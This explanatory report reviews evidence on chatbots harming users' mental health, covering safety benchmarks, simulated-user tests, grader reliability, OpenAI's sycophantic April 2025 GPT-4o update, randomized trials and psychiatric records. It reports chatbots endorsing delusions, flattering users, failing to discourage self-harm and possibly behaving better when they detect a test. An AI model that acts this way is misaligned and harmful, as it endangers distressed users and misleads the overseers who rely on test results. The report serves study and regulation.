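OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, gives slightly different numbers. Its self-harm scores rise from 87% to 93% for conversations about a user's intentions and from 81% to 89% for requests for instructions, compared with 77% to 91% in the main announcement. The addendum measures whether replies avoid content that OpenAI's policies forbid, which may be an easier standard than giving the desired reply, but the scores for the other two areas are almost identical in both documents. Neither document explains the discrepancy. A regulator who received only one of them would not know that the result depended on which test OpenAI chose to report.

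### Hard cases and ordinary use

OpenAI picked test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so the August model's score of 27% doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandled 73% of its conversations with people who showed signs of psychosis. OpenAI warns in both documents that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Hard conversations are useful because every recent model might score 99% on easy ones, and the test would then show neither progress nor differences between models.

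A score on hard cases can't show how many bad replies users receive. A chatbot might have a million conversations a day with distressed people, of which 1,000 are as hard as those in the test (all figures are invented). If it fails in 8% of the hard conversations, 80 people get a bad reply. If it also fails in one in 1,000 of the others, another 999 people do, and the test misses all of them. To find the total, someone has to examine real conversations, which OpenAI does separately.

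Hard cases can also make a new model look better than it is. OpenAI built its tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases in which its existing models had fallen short. A chatbot can give different replies to the same message, so even an unchanged model may do better on those cases the second time.

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations that they had selected because the chatbot had behaved badly. Most of the original conversations were with GPT-4o, and 86.2% of the scored replies showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a user's delusion. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same conversations again, 50.3% of its scored replies did. They had expected a drop because of how they chose the conversations, though differences between the ChatGPT product and the underlying model may also have contributed.

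How OpenAI chose the test conversations probably doesn't explain all of its 65-point gain on psychosis and mania. But a fairer comparison would use new conversations that it chose without looking at how either version replied.

### Long conversations

Tests of single replies miss harm that builds up over weeks, as it did with Lena, so developers have begun to test longer exchanges. In the GPT-5.1 system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI says its pre-release test conversations are closer to a "worst case". They are typically very long and contain bad replies from past models, so the new model has to depart from what it appears to have already told the user. For the October update, OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in longer conversations, but it didn't say how long these were.

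Academic researchers have published more detail. They use fixed scripts, replays of real conversations, or simulated users.

#### Fixed scripts

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages to 15 models, one a day, in November and December 2025. The invented user was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and moved gradually from odd experiences to psychotic ideas that involved the AI. Four psychology students rated each reply by whether the model had begun to treat the messages as possible signs of illness.

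Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, and it advised the user to take a break from chatbots on 28 of the 30 days. The researchers consider this premature, since a person with mild symptoms might feel rejected. GPT-4o did so on day 22. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did. GPT-5.1 Instant recognized the problem on day 7 but never suggested that the user spend less time with the chatbot. A test that scored only recognition would have missed this failure.

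Every model received the same messages, which makes the comparison fair, but the user can't react to the replies. If a chatbot had persuaded him on day 10 to see a doctor, he would still have sent the scripted message for day 11. Sterna and colleagues also ran only one conversation per model, so a second run might have produced a different ranking.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses shorter scripts, with 16 cases of 12 messages each. It scores whether a model confirms delusions, enables harm and offers help. Eight of the cases are paired with another version of the same theme, so that researchers can compare how a model responds to users who state their intentions openly and to users who only hint at them.

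#### Replayed conversations

Moore and colleagues took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had reported psychological harm. For each user message, they gave a model the real conversation up to that point, usually no more than 20 messages, and recorded its reply. Another model then checked the reply for one of 16 behaviors.

The models differed widely. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behavior in 15.6% of the relevant replies and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64.1%. Newer or larger models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, showed behavior such as romantic affection about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

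The most important result for regulators is that the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. Someone who writes every night, as Lena does, could exchange that many messages within weeks. Regulators therefore can't assume that a score from a 20-message test holds for the heaviest users.

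Replays preserve the odd and personal details of real conversations, but they can't show whether a better reply would have changed what the user wrote next. Moore and colleagues discarded each new reply and went back to the original conversation. Their material comes from only 18 people, and the researchers don't share longer extracts because they are so hard to anonymize.

#### Simulated users

A simulated user can react to a chatbot's replies. In Spiral-Bench, a test by the AI researcher Sam Paech, the language model Kimi K2 plays a trusting "seeker" who is easily drawn into strange theories. It holds 30 conversations of 20 turns with each chatbot. In the 2025 results that The Decoder reported, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 scored more than 86 points for safety, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

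Such rankings can become outdated quickly. In early October 2025, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested GPT-5 with 14 of Spiral-Bench's opening messages and compared the results with those from August for nominally the same version. The model had shown about ten times as much bad behavior as good in August, but roughly the reverse in October. OpenAI's October 3 update may be the reason.

The same study shows how much the product around a model can affect its behavior. Research assistants pasted the simulated user's messages into ChatGPT by hand and compared the replies with those from the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behavior through the API as in ChatGPT, where it referred users to outside help 40 times more often. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and ChatGPT did worse. A regulator therefore couldn't correct API results by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

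Total scores also did not show when each model suggested outside help. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5 did so about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, with a peak at the fourth turn, while GPT-5 did so increasingly often as the conversation became more worrying.

VERA-MH (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a test from the mental health company Spring Health, covers only suicide risk. It uses 100 invented users with different ages, histories and levels of openness. Ten are at no risk, to catch chatbots that raise false alarms. Each user has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. A second model answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious failings. The questions cover whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and was clear about its limits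 as an AI.

Testing one company's chatbot this way cost about $220 in computing in May 2026. At that price, a regulator could test 50 chatbots for $11,000, plus staff time. Cost is a weak reason for even a seven-person company that makes companion chatbots to skip such a test.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had clinicians rate 90 conversations from an earlier version with ten invented users. The chatbots were GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The worst category, "High Potential for Harm", made up 23.9% of the clinicians' ratings. According to the automated grader, the most common serious failing was that the chatbot didn't ask whether the user was suicidal or safe, which happened in half of the conversations.

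#### How realistic simulated users are

Language models don't naturally write like unhappy people. The first simulated users in VERA-MH wrote several tidy paragraphs and thanked the chatbot at length. After Belli and colleagues instructed the simulated users to match their personas' language and to leave if the conversation wasn't helping, many left in apparent frustration.

Even so, clinicians in the validation study rated the realism of the simulated users' writing style a median of 3 out of 5 and noticed that the users often repeated themselves. The clinicians' judgments of how openly each user talked about suicidal thoughts matched the designers' intent only 36.5% of the time. This is a serious weakness, because reserved users, such as Lena, who only hints at suicide, are the hardest for a chatbot to recognize.

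A simulated user may also do things that no patient could. In one conversation in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, the user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported from the ambulance and the hospital, apparently messaging the whole time. GPT-5 encouraged the user throughout, and it would be hard to decide whether that was good care or a failure to notice an implausible story.

Newer simulators are designed to imitate the causes of behavior. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulated patients on 516 published psychotherapy cases. For each patient, a model creates a network of thoughts, feelings, actions and events that affect one another. For example, anxiety might lead a patient to avoid talking about a problem, and the resulting isolation might make the anxiety worse. As trust grows, the patient may reveal more. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed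 simulated patients and rated SimAI's as more authentic, on average, than those of earlier systems. SimAI's patients also varied more from one conversation to the next.

This helps with the problem of reserved users, but a simulated patient who convinces a therapist isn't necessarily a realistic chatbot user. Belli and colleagues point out that people are usually much more direct with chatbots than in therapy. Simulators also can't show what happens to a person after the conversation, because when a simulated Lena stops writing, the program has ended.

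### Who decides what a good reply is

Even experienced clinicians disagree about replies to people in distress. In OpenAI's tests, they reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two clinicians who each approved 80% of replies at random would still agree 68% of the time.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much worse agreement. Three psychiatrists used the same instructions to rate 360 replies from four models on a five-point scale. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the qualities they rated, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a regulator would most want a clear answer.

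Interviews showed that the psychiatrists disagreed because they had different priorities, not because they were careless. One prioritized immediate safety, another keeping the person engaged, and another the person's culture. A reply that urges Lena to call a crisis line at once might please the first and worry the second, who might fear that she would stop talking. Hiring more psychiatrists and averaging their ratings wouldn't resolve the disagreement, since the average might correspond to a reply that none of them would give.

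Yet the clinicians who tested VERA-MH agreed fairly well, scoring 0.77 on a similar measure. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) also reports substantial agreement between people who graded replies to users with psychosis. The form of the questions probably explains much of the difference, because it's easier to agree on whether a chatbot gave a crisis number than on how good its reply was. VERA-MH's raters also trained together and worked for the same company.

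Whoever writes the narrow questions still has to decide what counts as good care, and some disagreement remains among the clinicians who answer them. When two of VERA-MH's clinicians gave different ratings, the most common split was between the best rating and the worst.

Clinicians are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of conversations for every update, so most tests use a language model to grade them. VERA-MH's automated graders agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. But they missed 15% to 23% of the clinicians' ratings in the worst category, depending on the model. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that model graders broadly follow human ratings but tend to give higher scores.

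A model used as a grader may also favor replies like its own. The evidence on this in VERA-MH was mixed, but Bentley and colleagues recommend that developers avoid grading a model with itself or a closely related one. A regulator could require grading by models from several companies, with clinicians checking a sample.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of pre-release testing for user harm involved an ordinary update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI began releasing on April 24, 2025, and finished releasing the next day. By April 27, it was clear that the updated model flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and the next day began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours.

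The company explained what had happened in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had tested the update in several ways:

- Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality.
- Safety tests looked mainly at misuse by malicious people, but also at questions about suicide and health.
- Experienced staff chatted with the model to see how it felt to use.
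- In a small A/B test, some users received the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings and how they used it.

The automated results were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some staff thought the model felt "slightly off", but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI hadn't told them to look for. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

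OpenAI gave more weight to good test results than to the unease of a few testers. The A/B test was bound to be misleading here because it measured approval, and people often like flattery. Approval was also part of the cause, because the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals the model learned from, which probably weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI thinks several changes that had looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem together.

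Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that OpenAI's leaders also received many puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These warnings came before the April update, so restoring the previous version could not have solved the whole problem.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. In October 2025, it announced that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models.

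The tests failed because nobody had asked the right question, and a law that only required OpenAI to document its tests wouldn't have changed that. Requiring a record of testers' objections and the reasons for overruling them might have helped. The FTC later took a similar approach when it asked companies why they had rejected safeguards.

### Tests that developers choose and train for

OpenAI wrote the definitions, picked the conversations and decided which results to publish. Its choice of test may matter a great deal. Its October model scored highest on emotional reliance, at 97%. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a lab at MIT found OpenAI's new model much better in simulated mental health crises, but still poor at responding when users felt addicted to chatbots. The outside test was worth doing because it may have covered somewhat different conversations.

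Developers also train their models on what they test. OpenAI, for example, uses the same taxonomies to teach a model how to reply and to score its replies. This is sensible if the taxonomies are right, but it means that a high score mainly shows that the training worked. Anything the taxonomies omit will be missing from both the training and the test.

Public tests have a similar problem. Anyone can download VERA-MH's 100 simulated users. The conversations are new each time, so a developer can't have its model memorize the answers, but it could train the model to do well with those particular users. It could also run the test ten times and publish only the best result. Belli and colleagues acknowledge both risks and note that outsiders would need to verify which version and settings a company had used.

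A model might also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with Lena. Replaying real conversations doesn't fully solve this problem. Moore and colleagues replaced names with invented ones to protect people's privacy, and some of the invented names included professional titles that look out of place in a casual chat. They mention this as a possible clue that the chat is a test, but don't report that any model detected it.

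### What a regulator could fix in advance

Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* recommends that lawmakers fund tests designed with clinicians, appoint independent evaluators, and require developers to report results and give outside auditors access to their models. To make results comparable across companies, a regulator would also have to settle several details before testing began.

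The regulator could publish sample conversations so that developers know what to expect, and keep the rest secret. It would need to replace the secret ones regularly, because a company sees every message that an evaluator sends to its servers. It should also choose the conversations without regard to which ones a particular company's model had failed.

Test conversations should match the length of heavy use as well as typical use. A regulator could require results at several points, such as 20, 100 and 400 messages, so that a chatbot that gets worse over time can't pass on its early replies alone. Tests should use the finished product, with memory switched on if users have it. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but neither VERA-MH nor *DelusionEval* tests memory. Companies could make testing much cheaper by giving evaluators automated access to the chatbot that the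 public uses, so that nobody has to paste messages by hand.

Age matters because a 13-year-old writes differently from an adult, and because an operator may turn on extra protections for children's accounts. Evaluators would therefore need accounts registered to different ages, and they should report the results separately by age.

VERA-MH is also limited to English, and most of its simulated users reflect life in the United States. Belli and colleagues warn against translating it automatically, because people hint at suicide differently in different languages. A European regulator would have to pay native speakers to produce new conversations and clinicians to grade them.

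The regulator would also have to set the number of conversations and the pass mark together. If a chatbot makes no serious mistakes in 200 conversations, its true failure rate in such conversations could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

A strict pass mark makes most sense for replies that hardly anyone would defend, such as telling a suicidal teenager how to kill herself or to hide her thoughts from her mother. Psychiatrists disagree about how soon a chatbot should urge a lonely user to seek help. On such questions, a regulator could publish each chatbot's results without a pass mark and let clinicians, parents and developers debate them.

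## Experiments, surveys and health records

Researchers have to study real people to learn whether a chatbot makes its users lonelier. The best way to test cause is a randomized trial, because assigning people to groups by chance spreads their other differences, such as recent breakups, roughly evenly across the groups. The maker of a medical chatbot would probably have to run such a trial for the FDA, and researchers now also run them on general assistants.

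### The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

In a trial described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Each of the nine combinations had about 109 people.

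Participants filled in questionnaires at the start and the end. The researchers used them to score four outcomes:

- loneliness, from 1 to 4
- socializing with real people, from 0 to 5
- emotional dependence on the chatbot, from 1 to 5
- problematic use, meaning compulsive or unhealthy use, from 1 to 5.

The researchers detected no significant effect of voice or conversation type on any of the four outcomes. Earlier analyses of the same data had reported some effects. For example, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reported that voice was associated with better well-being after controlling for how long people used the chatbot. That adjustment loses much of a randomized trial's protection against bias, because participants were randomly assigned to voice or text but chose how long to use the chatbot, and those with voice used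 it longer. Someone who typed for 20 minutes a day may have been keener on the chatbot, or lonelier, than someone who spoke to it for the same time.

Design could still make a difference despite the lack of significant effects. With about 327 people in each of the text and voice groups, a simple comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.) The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect, though adjusting for people's starting scores would have made it somewhat more sensitive.

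Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial also couldn't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one. Participants were slightly less lonely on average at the end, but they might have become less lonely without ChatGPT. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial of a well-being app at US universities, loneliness fell among students who had the app, but it also fell among those who didn't, probably because they were making friends as the semester went on. The app's effect was only the small difference between the two declines.

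#### Time spent with the chatbot

In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This result, the trial's most quoted, is only a correlation. The researchers adjusted for starting scores, but a setback during the four weeks could have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to chat.

People who trusted the chatbot more, saw it as a friend or had used companion chatbots before tended to be more dependent on it at the end of the study. The researchers treat these links as hypotheses to test. The links might help a company decide which users to monitor more closely, but they don't show that reducing a user's trust would reduce dependence.

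To find out whether long use itself causes harm, researchers would have to randomly assign the amount of use, for example by giving a random half of the participants a daily limit. Such an experiment would also directly test California's two-hour default for children.

#### The survey of ChatGPT users

Phang and colleagues also surveyed ChatGPT users in November 2024 and received 4,076 responses. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode (ChatGPT's spoken conversation feature) on at least one day. The other 2,333 came from randomly selected users of the same feature.

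The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. In both groups, only a minority saw it as a friend or preferred it to people.

These figures don't represent ChatGPT users in general. Even the comparison group consisted of voice users. OpenAI offered the survey in a pop-up on its website, but Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only in the phone app, so people who never opened the website couldn't answer. People who saw the pop-up could close it, and those in serious distress might be especially likely to do so.

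OpenAI could link each survey answer to the same person's use of ChatGPT, an advantage that outside researchers lack. A regulator could ask for the same linked data in future surveys, with users' consent, and for the number of people who saw the pop-up and ignored it.

### Trials of warmth, advice and flattery

Later trials have been larger and have isolated particular behaviors better. The most informative for emotional reliance is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers made five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B, from cold and formal to very warm, by adding a set of numbers to the model's internal calculations. This works more reliably than an instruction because users can't undo it through conversation.

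For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either emotional topics or politics, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations.

Warm versions were 11 points more engaging at first on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth session. Attachment grew, however. People were sadder when conversations with a warm version ended, by about 6 points on average, and this gap widened over the month. They were also more interested in having an AI companion in future. A company that tested a warm chatbot for a single session would therefore overestimate how much people would go on enjoying it and miss much of the attachment.

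Attachment was highest with a moderately warm version, and the warmest one put some people off. Kirk and colleagues placed 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale and found that models were becoming warmer. The typical 2025 model fell between the unmodified Llama and the version that produced the most attachment. Few other studies link a test of model behavior to an outcome in people, and regulators need more of them to interpret test scores.

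Kirk and colleagues also looked for a pattern they associate with dependency, in which a person wants the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one more person for every 11. I would treat the first figure cautiously because the pattern is a trend in people's ratings, not a diagnosis, and because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction. With a conventional two-sided test, the result would have been borderline statistically significant.

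Despite the attachment, warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. The margin of error for emotional health was 0.05 SD either way, so a large average effect over that time is unlikely. People who discussed emotional topics ended up slightly worse off than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD. Memory also had little effect on most outcomes. Adam's Law turns memory off by default for younger children, but the trial studied adults in short, supervised sessions, so it isn't strong evidence against that rule.

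#### Following a chatbot's advice

In another UK AI Security Institute study, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had asked about a personal problem said they had followed the advice, as did about 60% of the control group, whose chatbot had also made some suggestions.

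Chatbot advice on personal problems lowered well-being briefly, with no lasting difference from chatting about hobbies. Because both groups used a chatbot, this comparison can't show whether a conversation is better than none. Participants followed serious recommendations about as often as trivial ones, which suggests that many people will act on bad advice if they get it.

To protect participants from bad advice, the researchers used a second model to check each reply and replace any that looked harmful. They later judged that 0.09% of the replies had been potentially harmful, and that 22 participants would have received at least one without this check. Screening the replies was the right decision, but it meant the trial tested a safer chatbot than the one the public used.

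#### Sycophantic replies

Flattery is easier to study because researchers can vary it without exposing anyone to serious danger. In a study published in *Science*, more than 2,400 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that the sycophantic chatbot made people more convinced they were right and less willing to apologize, and that they trusted it more. People rated the two kinds as equally objective, so asking users is a poor way to detect flattery.

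The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic AI reduced people's willingness to repair a relationship by 28% when they imagined themselves in a conflict written by the researchers, but by only 10% when they discussed a real conflict in a live chat. The 10% figure is the better guide to ordinary use, though the researchers measured people's intentions and didn't check whether anyone apologized.

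For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 participants. One study lasted three weeks and used a sample matched to the US census. By the end of that study, users of a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social contacts. This is some of the best experimental evidence so far on how isolation might begin.

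When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose a style of reply, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood. Users in OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update showed the same preference.

#### Stopping and starting

Researchers can also measure the effect of chatbots by asking people to stop using them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), 306 people gave up AI for 14 days and 319 gave it up for one day. Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, and social interaction rose. This trial comes closer than the MIT and OpenAI trial to showing whether people would be better off with less AI. But participants knew which group they were in, and someone who has just given up chatbots for two weeks may expect to feel less lonely and answer accordingly. The trial also doesn't show whether the effect came from giving up companionship or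 help with work.

Purpose-built products can have the opposite effect. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,964 distressed Mexican women. Half got free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines a chatbot based on cognitive behavioral therapy with a mood diary and exercises, and the other half got access six months later. Over those six months, the app improved mental health by about 0.3 standard deviations, comparable to the effect of psychotherapy. Severe symptoms became less common, and the women became more likely to see a therapist.

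The result applies to the whole app, so the exercises may have contributed as much as the chatbot. Mindsurf also limits its chatbot to mental health and has professionals review some of the conversations, so the result may not apply to a general assistant that will discuss any topic late into the night.

The Mexican trial's finding about use is probably the most relevant to regulators. Fewer than 10% of the women with access were still using the app at six months, yet the benefits lasted, and the women who gained most weren't the heaviest users. Minutes of use, which the FTC and China both collect, can help identify people at risk, but they are a poor measure of whether a product helps or harms.

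### Why trials miss rare harms

If none of the 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial had a psychotic episode, the true rate over four weeks could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which among a billion users would be three million people. This estimate uses a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. If each person's risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3 divided by n.

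Showing that a chatbot raises a rare risk above its baseline rate is harder still. Imagine that 1 in 10,000 people have a psychotic episode with the old version of a chatbot and 2 in 10,000 do with the new one. At the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

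With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.0002, each group needs about 235,000 people, for a total of 470,000. Researchers would expect about 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other. Detecting a smaller increase requires far more people. If the baseline were 1 in 5,000 a year and the chatbot raised it by a tenth, each group would need more than 8 million people.

Even a precise average can miss severe harm to a small share of users. If a chatbot made one user in 100 worse by 2 SD, a severe decline, and left everyone else unchanged, the average would move by only 0.02 SD. That is well within the margin of error in Kirk and colleagues' trial, the most precise of those described above.

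Researchers can partly get around the rarity of crises by measuring more common signs that might precede them, such as lost sleep or distress when conversations end. A trial of 1,000 people is large enough to detect a substantial change in sleep. But nobody has yet shown how much an increase in such signs raises the risk of psychosis or suicide. Researchers could also recruit people at higher risk, such as patients with a history of psychosis, who relapse often enough for a trial to count relapses. Assigning them to a chatbot that might make them ill would be hard to justify, but assigning them a safer version or help with cutting down their use would raise fewer objections.

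### Surveys and cohorts

A representative survey chooses people so that the sample resembles the population in characteristics such as age and sex. It can estimate how many people use chatbots in risky ways, which trials and clinics can't. The estimates depend heavily on the question, including how often someone must use AI to be counted. Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of their British participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The sample was matched to the census, but it consisted of people willing to spend a month talking to an AI, so it may still differ from the population.

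Figures for teenagers vary just as widely, but they measure different things. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers use AI companions. According to Stanford, almost a third have used AI for "serious conversations" instead of reaching out to other people. In eSafety's survey of Australian children, 3% had received a harmful reply. The second and third figures are more relevant to Lena's situation than the first.

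*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 papers, reports a correlation between problematic use and symptoms of mental illness. A survey taken at one moment can find such a correlation but provides almost no evidence of whether one causes the other. Surveys also reach few of the people who matter most here, since someone in a manic episode is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire.

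A cohort study follows the same people over time, which at least shows what came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later. Among those who responded again, sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other people.

Only 439 of them (37%) returned. The remaining sample would look worse off than the full cohort if users who were doing well had lost interest in the app and the survey, and better off if users in crisis had dropped out. The researchers used a statistical correction for dropout, but such corrections rely on assumptions about the people who didn't respond. Everyone in the cohort was already an active user at the start, so the study has no data on how they were doing before they first used the chatbot.

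### Psychiatric records

Doctors' notes record events that trials rarely capture, such as hospital stays, delusions and suicide attempts. In Denmark, researchers searched the electronic records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. These terms appeared in the notes of 126 patients, and the notes of 38 suggested that chatbot use had harmed the patient's mental health. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the harms were mainly worse delusions, but also included suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Some other patients seemed to benefit, for example by using a chatbot to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

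*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers found 28 patients with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use appeared to have made it worse.

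| | Denmark | Vanderbilt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients whose records researchers searched | About 54,000 | 215,712 |
| Cases of apparent harm | 38 | 28 |
| Cases per 10,000 patients | 7 | 1.3 |
| What counted as a case | Any worsening of mental health | Worsening of psychosis only |

The Danish rate is five times as high mainly because the researchers counted more kinds of harm. They found delusions in 11 patients, or about 2 per 10,000, which is close to the American figure.

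Neither rate measures the risk of using a chatbot, because the denominator includes every patient, whether or not they had used ChatGPT, and leaves out everyone who never saw a psychiatrist. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of how many users and messages show signs of psychosis or mania. I don't think the comparison means much, since their figure counts diagnosed patients over more than three years and OpenAI's figures count users and messages in a week.

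Both searches also missed any case that a doctor didn't write down, and doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, calls his cases "the tip of the iceberg". Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) surveyed 812 psychotherapy outpatients at a German clinic for *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* and found that 245 of them, or 30%, had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Only 0.2% of patients in the Danish research had a chatbot mentioned in their notes. The German survey is more recent and the patients differ, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

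Diel and colleagues' own figures also require cautious interpretation. Of the patients who answered a question about personal crises, 61% had turned to a chatbot during one, and two-thirds of those found it unhelpful. But the clinic sees only people who still need treatment, so the data wouldn't include anyone who stayed away because a chatbot had helped them enough.

#### Trends and first episodes

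Recorded cases rose over time in both countries. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, although that period makes up only about 57% of the months that Bergson and colleagues searched. This doesn't establish that GPT-4o's sycophancy caused the increase, because many more people were using chatbots by then and doctors had begun to read about "AI psychosis" in the news. Østergaard attributes part of the Danish increase to this growing awareness.

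Seventeen of the 28 Vanderbilt patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychosis whose chatbot use seemed harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Doctors also ask more questions about recent changes when they first meet a patient, which may also help explain the difference. The researchers judged that a chatbot had set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 cases and had amplified existing symptoms in 18.

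None of this establishes cause, because nobody knows how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot. Individual case reports have the same limit. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The conversation shows how a chatbot can make treatment harder, but drugs had set off the episode. Shah and Morrin call for long-term population studies to find out how often such cases occur. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a study planned by UCSF and Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which should at least show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

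### What a regulator could require

#### Trials before major changes

A regulator could require a trial before a company adds a feature such as memory, a voice or a new personality to a chatbot with many users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD in loneliness, the company would need about 1,570 people for each version. Kirk and colleagues recruited more than 2,000 people in total, and 89% of them completed the four weeks, so any large developer could run a trial of the size needed.

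A trial before release should last at least four weeks, because the enjoyment people report in the first session fades while attachment grows. A month's delay seems small for a feature that users will have for years, but it would be excessive for every minor update and would hold up safety fixes. The trial should also include a group that keeps the old version, and preferably another that uses no chatbot. If the product is open to teenagers, some of the participants should be teenagers, since the largest trials so far recruited adults.

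#### Randomized rollouts

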